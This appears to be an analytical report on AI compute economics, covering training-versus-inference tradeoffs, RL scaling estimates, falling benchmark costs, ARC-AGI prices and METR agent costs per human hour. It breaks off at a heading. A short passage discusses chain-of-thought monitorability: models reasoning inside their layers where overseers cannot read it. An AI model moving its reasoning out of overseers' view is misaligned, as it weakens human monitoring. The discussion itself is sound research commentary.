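Suppose a company plans to spend $1 billion on training a model whose answers will cost one cent each. It could instead spend $100 million on training a smaller model and have it reason for longer. If the smaller model needs 14 times as many tokens for the same quality, and each token costs about a third as much, an answer costs 4.4 cents. The company saves $900 million on training and pays 3.4 cents more for every answer, so it saves money overall only if the model gives fewer than about 26 billion answers.

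The result depends heavily on both the exchange rate and the price of the smaller model's tokens:

| Tokens needed by the smaller model | Price of its tokens | Cost per answer | Answers at which the saving is used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 times as many | About a third | 4.4 cents | 26 billion |
| 25 times as many | About a third | 7.9 cents | 13 billion |
| 14 times as many | 1.4 times lower, as with gpt-oss | 9.9 cents | 10 billion |
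| 14 times as many | The same | 14 cents | 6.9 billion |

A product that answers a billion questions a day would use up the saving from training less in one to four weeks. Training less is much better for a research group that asks a few million difficult questions, provided the smaller model can solve them at all.

A company that knows in advance how it will run its model can also train it differently. Roberts and colleagues asked which model does best when the budgets for training and inference are both fixed. With a given inference budget, a model with a tenth of the parameters can make ten times as many attempts. Using a formula fitted to 106 small models, they found that the best choice was a much smaller model, trained on far more text, than under the usual recipe of about 20 training tokens per parameter. They then trained models this way, and these did better than conventional ones,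 even after further training on examples.

All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Commercial developers have still moved in the same direction. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the number of parameters has fallen by about 42% a year relative to what the recipe recommends for the same training compute, probably because developers want to serve many customers cheaply as well as support long reasoning.

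### Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning

These exchange rates mostly compare inference with pretraining. Ord estimated a much worse rate for reinforcement learning (RL) from the two panels of OpenAI's o1 chart. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but the spacing of the marks suggests that each panel covers a hundredfold increase. Accuracy on the AIME rises from about 20% to 80% in the inference panel, or 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, and from about 33% to 66% in the RL panel, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

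Ord describes the slope for RL compute as almost exactly half the slope for inference compute. RL therefore needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times (100 × 100) more RL compute. Without rounding the ratio of the slopes to a half, the same readings give about 4,300 times.

Later charts seemed to fit Ord's rule. In one from the launch of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, accuracy on a version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. OpenAI had used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the rule would predict. o3 also needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks. That comparison is weaker evidence, because Ord didn't know how much RL compute GPT-5 had used and could say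 only that a tenfold increase over o3 would fit.

Combined with Ord's rate for pretraining, this means a developer can get roughly the improvement between one early GPT generation and the next by using 100 times as much compute for pretraining, 1,000 times as much for inference or a million times as much for RL.

At first, RL improved models with little added compute. Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases total training compute by only about 9%, and gives the same benefit as tripling the number of tokens in every answer. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 suggested that xAI had reached this point by July 2025. Ord concluded that the gains RL could provide with little added compute were nearly over, and that longer thinking would have to provide most of the further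 gains from compute.

### Why the figure of 10,000 is uncertain

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the evidence is too limited to support such a precise rule. Ord had to read the slopes off a few points on charts without numbers, and outsiders don't know the training details that can change those slopes.

Small differences in slope greatly change how much RL compute is needed, because they affect the exponent. To raise a score by 60 points, a developer needs 10,000 times the RL compute if each tenfold increase adds 15 points, 1,000 times if it adds 20, and 100 times if it adds 30. In the last case, a tenfold increase in RL compute would add as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute.

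Better algorithms can make a difference of that size. Denain points to a study in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of another, although at much smaller scales than OpenAI's. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it developed o1 and o3, because RL was then a small part of the cost of training. Denain expects that better methods and more varied practice tasks have since improved the returns. That is plausible, but the companies haven't published the curves that would show it.

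Denain accepts that when a model can already solve a task with more thinking, using more inference often takes less compute than doing more RL. But RL can also let a model do tasks it couldn't do before at any inference budget, including many of METR's longer tasks. An exchange rate based on AIME scores doesn't capture this, because o1 could already solve many AIME problems.

### Why more attempts stop helping

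Repeated attempts can replace the most training when answers are easy to check. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate in Epoch AI's overview that using a million times as much inference compute can then reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000. When answers are hard to check, the tradeoff stops at about 28 times the inference compute and a tenfold reduction in training compute. Each tenfold increase in inference compute saves less training compute on average when answers are easy to check, but the savings continue much further.

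Without a checker, a user might take the most common answer, a method called voting. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and makes the same mistake 40% of the time. Over a few attempts, the right answer may be the most common by chance, but over thousands the wrong one almost always will be, so more attempts make the result worse. As attempts increase, the accuracy of voting therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the right answer is the model's most likely one. This is why voting stopped improving in the mathematics experiments of Brown and colleagues.

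An imperfect checker has a similar limit. If a model is right with probability *p*, and the checker accepts every right answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones, then the chance that an accepted answer is right is

p / (p + f × (1 − p))

If a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and a model is right once in a thousand attempts, only 9% of the accepted answers are right. More attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. With the same checker and a better-trained model that is right 10% of the time, 92% of accepted answers are right.

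Even a perfect checker can't help much if the model almost never finds the answer. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem in half of a benchmark and a one in 100,000 chance on each of the rest. It scores 40% with one attempt per problem and 50% with ten. On the hard half, it needs about 69,000 attempts for an even chance of solving any one problem. If it instead had a 40% chance on every problem, ten attempts at each would solve 99% of them. Roberts and colleagues warn that forecasts based on the average score therefore overestimate the value of repeated attempts, and they model the spread of difficulty instead.

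A long chain of reasoning can do more than independent attempts, because the model can build on partial results and correct its errors. But the reasoning still depends on what the model has learned. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that a model below a certain size can't learn rare and complex tasks even from unlimited data, because common tasks take up its limited capacity. This limits how far developers can shrink a model and compensate with longer reasoning. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, only newer models could solve some tasks, even with equal token budgets, which fits the same pattern.

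### Reasoning without writing it down

Better pretraining can also replace some of the written reasoning. A model does some computation inside its network each time it produces a token. If that computation is enough to solve a problem, the model doesn't have to write out the steps, and the customer doesn't have to pay for them.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by Wang and colleagues, links this ability to how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The usual measure is perplexity:

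perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without written steps. Some changes to the design of the network also helped. In contrast, RL and training on text written by other models mainly affected how well a model could control what its written reasoning showed.

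The link has become more important because pretraining is improving again. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki published perplexity figures for OpenAI's models and argued that developers should use perplexity to track progress. Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the figures barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. They improve a great deal from GPT-5.3 onwards, and OpenAI has an even better model that it hasn't released.

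The flat stretch supports Ord's account of the period up to late 2025, when OpenAI's progress came mostly from RL and longer reasoning. The later gains undermine the forecast that longer thinking would be the main remaining way to improve models. Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artifact of OpenAI's measurement method. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text. A change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may also have affected the older figures.

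A model that can answer without writing out its reasoning could save a lot of compute. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 100 tokens of answer, and its successor can give the same answer without the reasoning. Even if the successor is larger and uses three times as much compute per token, it uses a seventh as much compute for the whole response. Denain observed in February that the ability to reason within a single token seemed to be growing exponentially, and that reinforcement learning didn't seem to be the cause.

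Not all of this progress comes from more pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity but also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its data through the same layers several times. Such a model does more computation for each token. Comparing token counts would then make the model seem to think less than it does, because part of its thinking would happen inside the layers instead of in visible tokens.

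People can also read a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing, which is a reason to keep paying for that reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model at high reasoning effort could match a larger one at low effort, at a higher inference cost. A developer that wants to follow its model's reasoning may therefore choose the smaller model even when the larger one would be cheaper to run.

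## How quickly does an expensive capability become cheap?

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has recently fallen by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, although estimates range from less than 2 to several hundred. Over the same period, the cost of setting a new record has risen. An ability that is expensive today may therefore be cheap in two or three years, but by then the best available performance will probably cost more than it does now.

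### The same score for a third of the money

In Epoch AI's reply to Ord, Jean-Stanislas Denain argues that the burden of inference cost is real but may not last. For example, in April 2025, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini used about 43 million tokens at high effort to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million tokens.

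GPT-5.2 used 8.6 times fewer tokens than the earlier run, but each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists GPT-5.2 at $14 per million output tokens. At that price, its five million tokens cost $70, and the earlier run must have cost around $200.

A threefold fall in cost over eight months is about a fivefold fall over a year, since 3 to the power 12/8 is 5.2. One benchmark and two models can't establish a trend, and Denain gives a 5- to 10-fold fall per year only as a very rough estimate. If costs fell tenfold each year, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

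### Where the savings come from

We can break the cost of an answer into three factors:

cost of an answer = tokens × computation per token × price of computation

The savings multiply. If a new model uses half as many tokens, each token takes half as much computation, and the price of computation falls by a third, an answer costs a sixth as much.

Developers can reduce the number of tokens by training models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. They can reduce the computation per token by making models smaller. Better training methods let a small model match an older, larger one. Distillation speeds this up by training the small model to imitate the reasoning an expensive model writes out on many problems, so the small model doesn't have to discover the methods itself.

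Better serving software lets the same chips produce more tokens. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model generate them one by one. A model keeps intermediate results for all the text it has processed, and these take up scarce memory. The software can compress them, move them to cheaper memory or pack them more tightly.

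Chips have improved more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), their performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the average rate, chips alone would have cut the cost of the FrontierMath score by a factor of 1.3 in eight months, and a tenfold fall would take almost six years.

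Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes by looking at open-weight models. Any provider can run such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the computation. Among models on the price-performance frontier, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year for open models and 5.3-fold for all models. The researchers attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins. They then divide the open-model trend by 1.43 for cheaper hardware and call the rest algorithmic progress. The same steps give similar algorithmic progress on the mock AIME, but a much larger effect of margins:

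| Cause | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Algorithmic progress here covers everything left over, including better training data and distillation. The first row may also include technical advantages that closed developers keep to themselves, since those would make closed models cheaper, just as a lower margin would.

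### How spending on answers can become training

Distillation can also let a developer use the compute for long reasoning once, when preparing training data, rather than for every answer. The developer gives its current model a large set of problems and has it reason at length about each one or attempt each many times. Software then checks the answers, for instance by running a program's tests, and discards the wrong ones. The developer trains a new model on the remaining solutions, and may first remove false starts or keep only the shortest solutions.

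A model trained on solutions that an older model found through long search learns to reach them more directly, so it needs less thinking for the same problems. With as much thinking as before, it can solve harder problems, and its solutions to those can train the next model. Ord has described this loop as a way for inference to feed back into training.

Suppose a company's model solves a certain kind of problem on one attempt in 20, and each attempt costs 10 cents. A right answer then costs $2 on average, so solving a million such problems costs $2 million. If training on these solutions raises the success rate to one in two, a right answer costs 20 cents. The company saves $1.80 on each later answer and recovers the $2 million after about 1.1 million answers, leaving aside the cost of the training run. With more customers, the $2 million is spread over more answers, as with any other training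 expense.

The loop depends on good checking. When right answers are rare, most of the answers that pass are wrong even if the checker seldom accepts a wrong one, and the new model would learn from those mistakes. The method therefore suits mathematics and programming better than essays or business plans, for which nobody has a cheap and strict test.

Developers have openly trained game-playing programs this way for years, including Jones's Hex programs. Developers of language models also openly train small models on the reasoning of larger ones. But outsiders can only infer how much the leading companies use compute-intensive answers from one generation of models to train the next.

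Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for this loop are in place, because models have become smaller relative to their training compute and long solutions have become cheaper to generate. But the data don't show that the loop is happening. Companies would also make smaller models just to serve customers cheaply, and GPT-5.2 may have needed fewer tokens on FrontierMath because of better pretraining.

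### Why the estimates differ so much

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for models on the price-performance frontier, the price of a given score fell each year by a factor of 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on the mock AIME and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified. The 90% confidence interval for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, runs from 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 means that the price rose, so the data for this benchmark are compatible with no fall.

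Most models were not on the frontier, and prices fell more slowly when the researchers included them. The rate was 3.8 on GPQA Diamond and 1.2 for open models alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for something other than a cheap benchmark score, such as speed. A customer gets the full saving only by regularly switching to the best-value model.

The rate also depends on how high the score is. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Cheaper chips would explain almost all of the smaller drop. A plausible reason for the difference is that small models could already reach the low scores, so developers couldn't shrink the models much further. The first models to reach a high score tend to be large or to reason at length, which leaves more room for savings.

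Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found much faster price declines in 2025. Whenever a model set a record on one of six benchmarks, they tracked the cheapest later model that matched its score. The price per token at a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50.

The fastest of these rates, roughly 900-fold per year, is extrapolated to a full year from only four models released over seven months in 2024. In those seven months, the price per million tokens for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 60-fold.

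Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimate to measuring the cost of a whole benchmark run instead of a token, covering a later period, and including almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Measuring the whole run matters because reasoning models may have cheap tokens but use many more of them. Cottier and colleagues excluded reasoning models for that reason. For the models they included, they found that the cost of a run had fallen about as fast as the price per token, with a difference of at most a factor of two.

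The second reason is less convincing. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast in the early years, but Cottier and colleagues found the opposite. When they used only models released since January 2024, their median rose from 50 to 200. Cottier and colleagues' choice of starting points probably explains more of the gap. Each of their trends begins with a model that had just set a record, and such models are often expensive. Their figures are therefore closer to Gundlach and colleagues' rate for the highest scores than to their average.

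Ruiloba Portilla estimated the cost of reaching given scores on Artificial Analysis' composite index, counting the tokens used. The median fall was 73-fold a year. An average weighted toward the more precise trends was about 32,000-fold, mainly because the trend for one score level began with o1, which was very expensive. Without that level, the weighted average was 27-fold.

Prices fall much more slowly if we don't hold capability constant. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted models into price tiers and found that the price of a token halved every 1.10 years for economy models (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones (1.6-fold). An economy model in 2026 is far better than one from 2024, so customers in that tier got much of the benefit as better answers instead of lower prices.

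| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | Cost of a run at a fixed score | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, OTIS Mock AIME | Cost of a run at a fixed score | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Cost of a run at a fixed score | 4.7 (0.7 to 32) |
| Cottier and colleagues | Price per token at a fixed score | Median 50 (range 9 to 900) |
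| Ruiloba Portilla | Cost of a composite index at a fixed score | Median 73, or 27 when weighted without the outlier |
| Du | Price per token within a tier | 1.6 to 1.9 |

A 5- to 10-fold drop in price is a reasonable assumption for an ability that good models have had for some time. An ability that only the newest models have may get cheaper faster at first, but those estimates are much less certain.

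### How long a customer has to wait

If an ability costs *K* times what a customer can pay, and its price falls by a factor of *f* each year, then

wait in years = log K / log f

An ability that is 100 times too expensive becomes affordable after two years if prices fall tenfold a year, and after 2.9 years if they fall fivefold. The table below shows the wait for other cases, including the slowest and fastest rates of price decline for GPQA scores.

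| Yearly fall in price | 10 times too expensive | 100 times too expensive | 1,000 times too expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 4.3 years | 8.7 years | 13 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 31-fold | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 2 years |

The time a capability takes to become cheap grows only with the logarithm of its starting price, so even a very high starting price adds just a few years if the price keeps falling fast. If the price falls 1.7-fold a year instead of fivefold, the same capability takes about three times as long to become cheap.

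### Why record performance became more expensive

The cost of reaching a fixed score fell, but the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. They explain that both trends can hold if a better score takes much more inference. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement requires 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

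Suppose a score of 50% costs $1 today, 70% would cost $100 and 90% would cost $10,000, and all three prices fall tenfold a year:

| Score | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| 70% | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| 90% | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |

If the record score is 50% in year 0, 70% in year 1 and 90% in year 2, the cost of reaching the record rises from $1 to $10 to $100, even though each score gets cheaper to reach over time.

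A customer with a fixed budget of $1 can buy the first record at once, the second after a year and the third after two years. The delay keeps growing. If the cost of a record rises by a factor of *r* each year, the record of year *n* is rⁿ times too expensive when it appears, so the wait is

n × log r / log f

When *r* and *f* are equal, this customer can afford year 3's record in year 6 and sees progress at half the speed of the frontier. If the cost of a record rises threefold a year and prices fall tenfold, the customer sees progress at about two-thirds of the frontier's speed. If the cost rises 18-fold and prices fall fivefold, the customer sees it at about a third. Real prices change less regularly, but the calculation shows how Denain and Ord can both be right. Each ability eventually becomes cheap, but the newest ones can remain expensive for as long as companies keep using more inference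 to reach them.

Savings on inference don't necessarily lower total spending. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because new models were larger and reasoned for longer. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models cost thousands of dollars.

### What it cost to solve ARC-AGI

The cost of solving ARC-AGI puzzles shows how fast costs can fall and how hard they are to measure. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much compute.

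OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so ARC Prize had to estimate one. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded the original estimate of $6,677 for the cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles. That works out at $60 per million tokens, a rate that comes to about $20 for each of the 100 unpublished puzzles. ARC Prize gave no cost for the larger run at the time.

In March 2025, ARC Prize began basing its cost estimates on the price of o1-pro, which was ten times as high as the one it had used before. *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, by ARC Prize, therefore lists the cheaper setting at $200 per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the next version of the benchmark, estimates $20,000 per puzzle for the larger run. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. It now puts the cheaper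 setting at about $27 per puzzle and the larger run at $4,560.

The estimated cost of o3's cheaper setting went from $20 to $200 to $27 per puzzle, although the number of tokens it had used stayed at 33.5 million. ARC Prize's table still mixes two of these token prices. It lists $167 per puzzle for the cheaper setting on the public set, but at $80 per million tokens the figure would be $22.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 is hard to compare cleanly with the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that it was a different model with less inference compute, and that OpenAI had not trained it directly on the puzzles. In June, ARC Prize reported that it scored 60.8% at $0.50 per puzzle, which was much cheaper than the preview but 15 points lower.

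In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.49 per puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The price of scoring about 75% had therefore fallen by a factor of 40, 400 or 55 in eleven months, depending on which of the three estimates of o3's cost one uses.

The price of higher scores fell further. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, about 1/390 of the per-puzzle cost of o3's larger run a year before. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 93.0% at $1.88 per puzzle.

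Vahdati and colleagues caution that the 390-fold fall in cost largely reflects fewer parallel attempts. One of o3's 1,024 samples cost about $4.45, less than GPT-5.2 Pro's whole answer. Needing fewer attempts does save customers money, but o3's larger run was a very expensive starting point. It scored 11.8 points higher than the smaller run for 172 times the compute, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a model that scores only 5 points higher at every budget can match the old score at about a tenth of the cost.

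Cheaper open models improved too. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system that scored 57.5% at $0.25 per puzzle, using a general-purpose open model with no special training for the benchmark. A 2024 system had scored 53.6% at about $29 per puzzle, though under a different test procedure. The newer system's savings came partly from how it organized the model's work.

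Other teams shifted more of the cost from answering puzzles to preparing their models. The winner of the 2025 ARC Prize contest scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, at a cost that ARC Prize puts at $0.20 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues report that the leading teams had trained their small models beforehand on hundreds of thousands of artificial examples.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. Testing a leading model on it costs tens of thousands of dollars (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only its own notes. With software that also preserved the model's earlier reasoning, Astra scored 99.9% for $19,000.

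With the standard software, Astra's run cost more with reasoning turned off (almost $50,000, with a score of 35.2%) than at the highest reasoning setting ($26,000). This is probably because a model that plans less makes more moves, and each move requires another call to the model.

### Cheap scores and reliable work

A cheaper model that matches an expensive model's benchmark score may not do equally good work. Denain notes that heavily distilled models seem to fail more easily on tasks unlike those they trained on. They also tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in price may overstate how much cheaper equally good work has become. A model may also need a minimum size to work well as a general agent, which would limit how far distillation can reduce costs.

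The same concern applies to the finding in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed frontier models by a year or less. The comparison relied mainly on benchmarks such as GPQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Developers can also tune their systems to a benchmark. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, and at the time ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) warn in *ARC Prize 2025* of new forms of contamination, in which models benefit from knowledge of a benchmark even if they have not seen the test puzzles. The company Poetiq later reached 75% on ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.2 by adjusting its prompts and code. The Decoder reported an objection that this approach was specific to ARC-AGI and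 might not transfer to real tasks.

If tuning models to benchmarks becomes more common over time, the price of a given ability will seem to fall faster than it really does, because scores will overstate the ability of later models more than that of earlier ones. Cottier and colleagues thought that using knowledge of benchmarks to guide training had become more common since 2024, the same period in which they found the fastest price declines.

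Prices can fall even when costs don't. If a company charges $10 for an answer that costs it $5 to produce, competition can halve the price, but only once. Cottier and colleagues found no clear evidence that lower margins explained the price declines. However, Gundlach and colleagues saw a sudden price drop among closed models with middling GPQA scores but not among open models, which suggests competition. A price set below cost to attract customers may later rise.

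Companies seldom cut the price of an existing closed model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change in their data, so customers mostly get lower costs by moving to a new model, whose tokens may be more expensive. GPT-5.2's output tokens cost 40% more than its predecessor's, but OpenAI argued that the model's efficiency would lower the total cost of complex tasks. Spending on output tokens falls only if the model uses at least 29% fewer of them.

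In 2026, some new models cost more per token than their predecessors and others cost less. GPT-5.5 launched at twice the price of GPT-5.4, whereas Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1 and $40 for its successor, Fable 5.2. Gundlach and colleagues found that old models sometimes became more expensive too, because the cheapest providers had stopped offering them. Users of those models then have to pay more or test whether a newer one can do the same work.

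## Are AI agents becoming more expensive relative to human workers?

AI agents cost more per task than they used to, but they also take on longer tasks. In METR's tests, which mostly cover software, leading models have solved tasks near the limit of their ability for a few percent of what a person would cost, and this share shows no sign of growing. Agents cost far more when users push them to do as much as they can. On one open-ended research problem, the agents METR tested in 2026 were more cost-effective than people only up to budgets of a few thousand dollars.

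### Hourly costs on METR's chart

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation calculates a model's time horizon. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to the model's chance of success. Such a curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (L/H)ᵏ)

where *L* is the time a task takes a person and *k* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon, because the chance is one half when *L* equals *H*. With *k* at 1, the model would solve one in three tasks twice as long as its horizon.

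Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, but the usual graph of them leaves out the cost of running the models. Ord raised this in December 2025, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* If the horizon triples in a year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the cost of agents relative to people stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, the newest agents become less competitive with people on cost even as they become more capable.

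Ord therefore looked at the hourly cost, meaning the cost of a task at the model's horizon divided by the number of hours the task takes a person. An agent that spends $20 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $10 an hour, even if the agent finishes in ten minutes.

Ord compared costs using a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. METR's total spending was unsuitable because METR lets each model work until its performance stops improving, and sometimes pays for far more work than the model needed to get there. The chart plots the time horizon reached against the money spent per task, with both axes logarithmic. The line for people is almost straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise and then flatten.

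On this chart, points with the same hourly cost *h* lie on a diagonal, because

log(horizon) = log(cost) − log(h)

For each model, Ord drew the cheapest diagonal that touches its curve and called the point of contact the sweet spot. Up to that point, spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by more than 1%. Beyond it, the gain is less than 1%. Ord also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledges that this threshold is arbitrary, but it falls roughly where the curves visibly flatten.

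The human engineers in the chart cost $120 an hour. Ord read these costs for the agents:

| Model | Where on its curve | Cost per human hour | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 | 11% |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
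| GPT-5 | Tasks of 2 hours | $120 | 100% |
| o3 | Its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | 290% |

By these figures, GPT-5 cost about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour one, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, o3 cost $525 for work that a person would do for $180.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, part of the growth in the horizons METR measured came from unsustainable increases in spending, and practical use of agents would fall further behind what they could do in tests.

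The evidence was thin, and Ord listed most of its weaknesses. The chart covers only a few models, and Ord didn't calculate the correlation or plot hourly cost against release date. Some curves jump at the end because the model didn't submit its answer until its budget had almost run out, which makes it hard to tell where they level off.

The most serious problem is that METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. These two models account for most of the high hourly costs, so such an error would affect both the trend and the comparison with wages. Ord also checked a second METR chart that shows tokens instead of dollars. Models with longer horizons still used more tokens, but the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others was smaller.

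### Larger tasks or more spending on the same task

In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that people were using the term "inference scaling" for two different things. An agent may spend more because it takes on a task that would also cost more with a human worker, or because it spends more on a task of the same size. The cost ratio separates the two:

cost ratio = agent's cost / (human hours × hourly wage)

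A program that takes a person ten hours to write will usually need more code, tests and tokens than one that takes an hour. If the agent's cost and the person's wages for the task both rise tenfold, the cost ratio stays the same, and Greenblatt wouldn't count the agent's higher cost as inference scaling.

Companies can let an agent's cost rise relative to a person's only so far. If an agent costs 3% as much as a person, its cost for the same work can rise about 33-fold before the person becomes cheaper, and a company can use up that margin only once. Longer tasks don't reduce the margin if the cost ratio stays the same. Ord's argument that customers won't pay for ever more inference is therefore much weaker if the work grows in proportion to the cost.

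A reader of Greenblatt's post proposed a test that compares how fast costs and horizons double. If the horizon doubles every four months and the cost of a task at the horizon doubles every three, then in a year the horizon grows eightfold and the cost 16-fold, so the ratio of AI cost to human cost doubles. If the horizon and the cost double at the same rate, the ratio stays constant.

Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 had come from AI agents doing longer tasks at a similar cost relative to humans, but illustrated this with invented data. The exceptions included the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, which Greenblatt thought had probably learned to make good use of far more inference relative to human cost. Where answers are easy to check, an agent might need eight times the compute to double its time horizon. As the human cost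 would only double, the agent's cost relative to a human's would quadruple each time.

Ord replied in the comments that METR's chart looked even better for agents at low budgets than Greenblatt had assumed. Some horizons seemed to grow with the fifth power of spending, so doubling the spending made the horizon 32 times as long. But newer models didn't always do better than older ones at the same budget. The curves of o1, o3 and GPT-5 crossed, and o1 did better than the other two at small token budgets. Ord had also noticed that sweet spots and saturation points could become more expensive per hour even when the newer model was better at every budget. Ord agreed with Greenblatt that one kind of inference scaling was a problem and another wasn't, but was not sure Greenblatt had drawn the line in the right place.

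In the comments on the EA Forum copy of the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt responded by raising a problem with the chart. METR had let each model work with a large budget and calculated what it would have achieved if someone had stopped it earlier. Suppose an agent spends $5 exploring and then writes the solution for another dollar. The chart would show no success at $5, although the agent might have solved the task for $2 if it had known that $2 was the limit. This may partly explain why the curves start so steeply, and the true cost at the sweet spot may be lower than Ord's figure. Ord agreed that the curves don't show the best a model can do at each budget.

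### What agents spent on the tasks they solved

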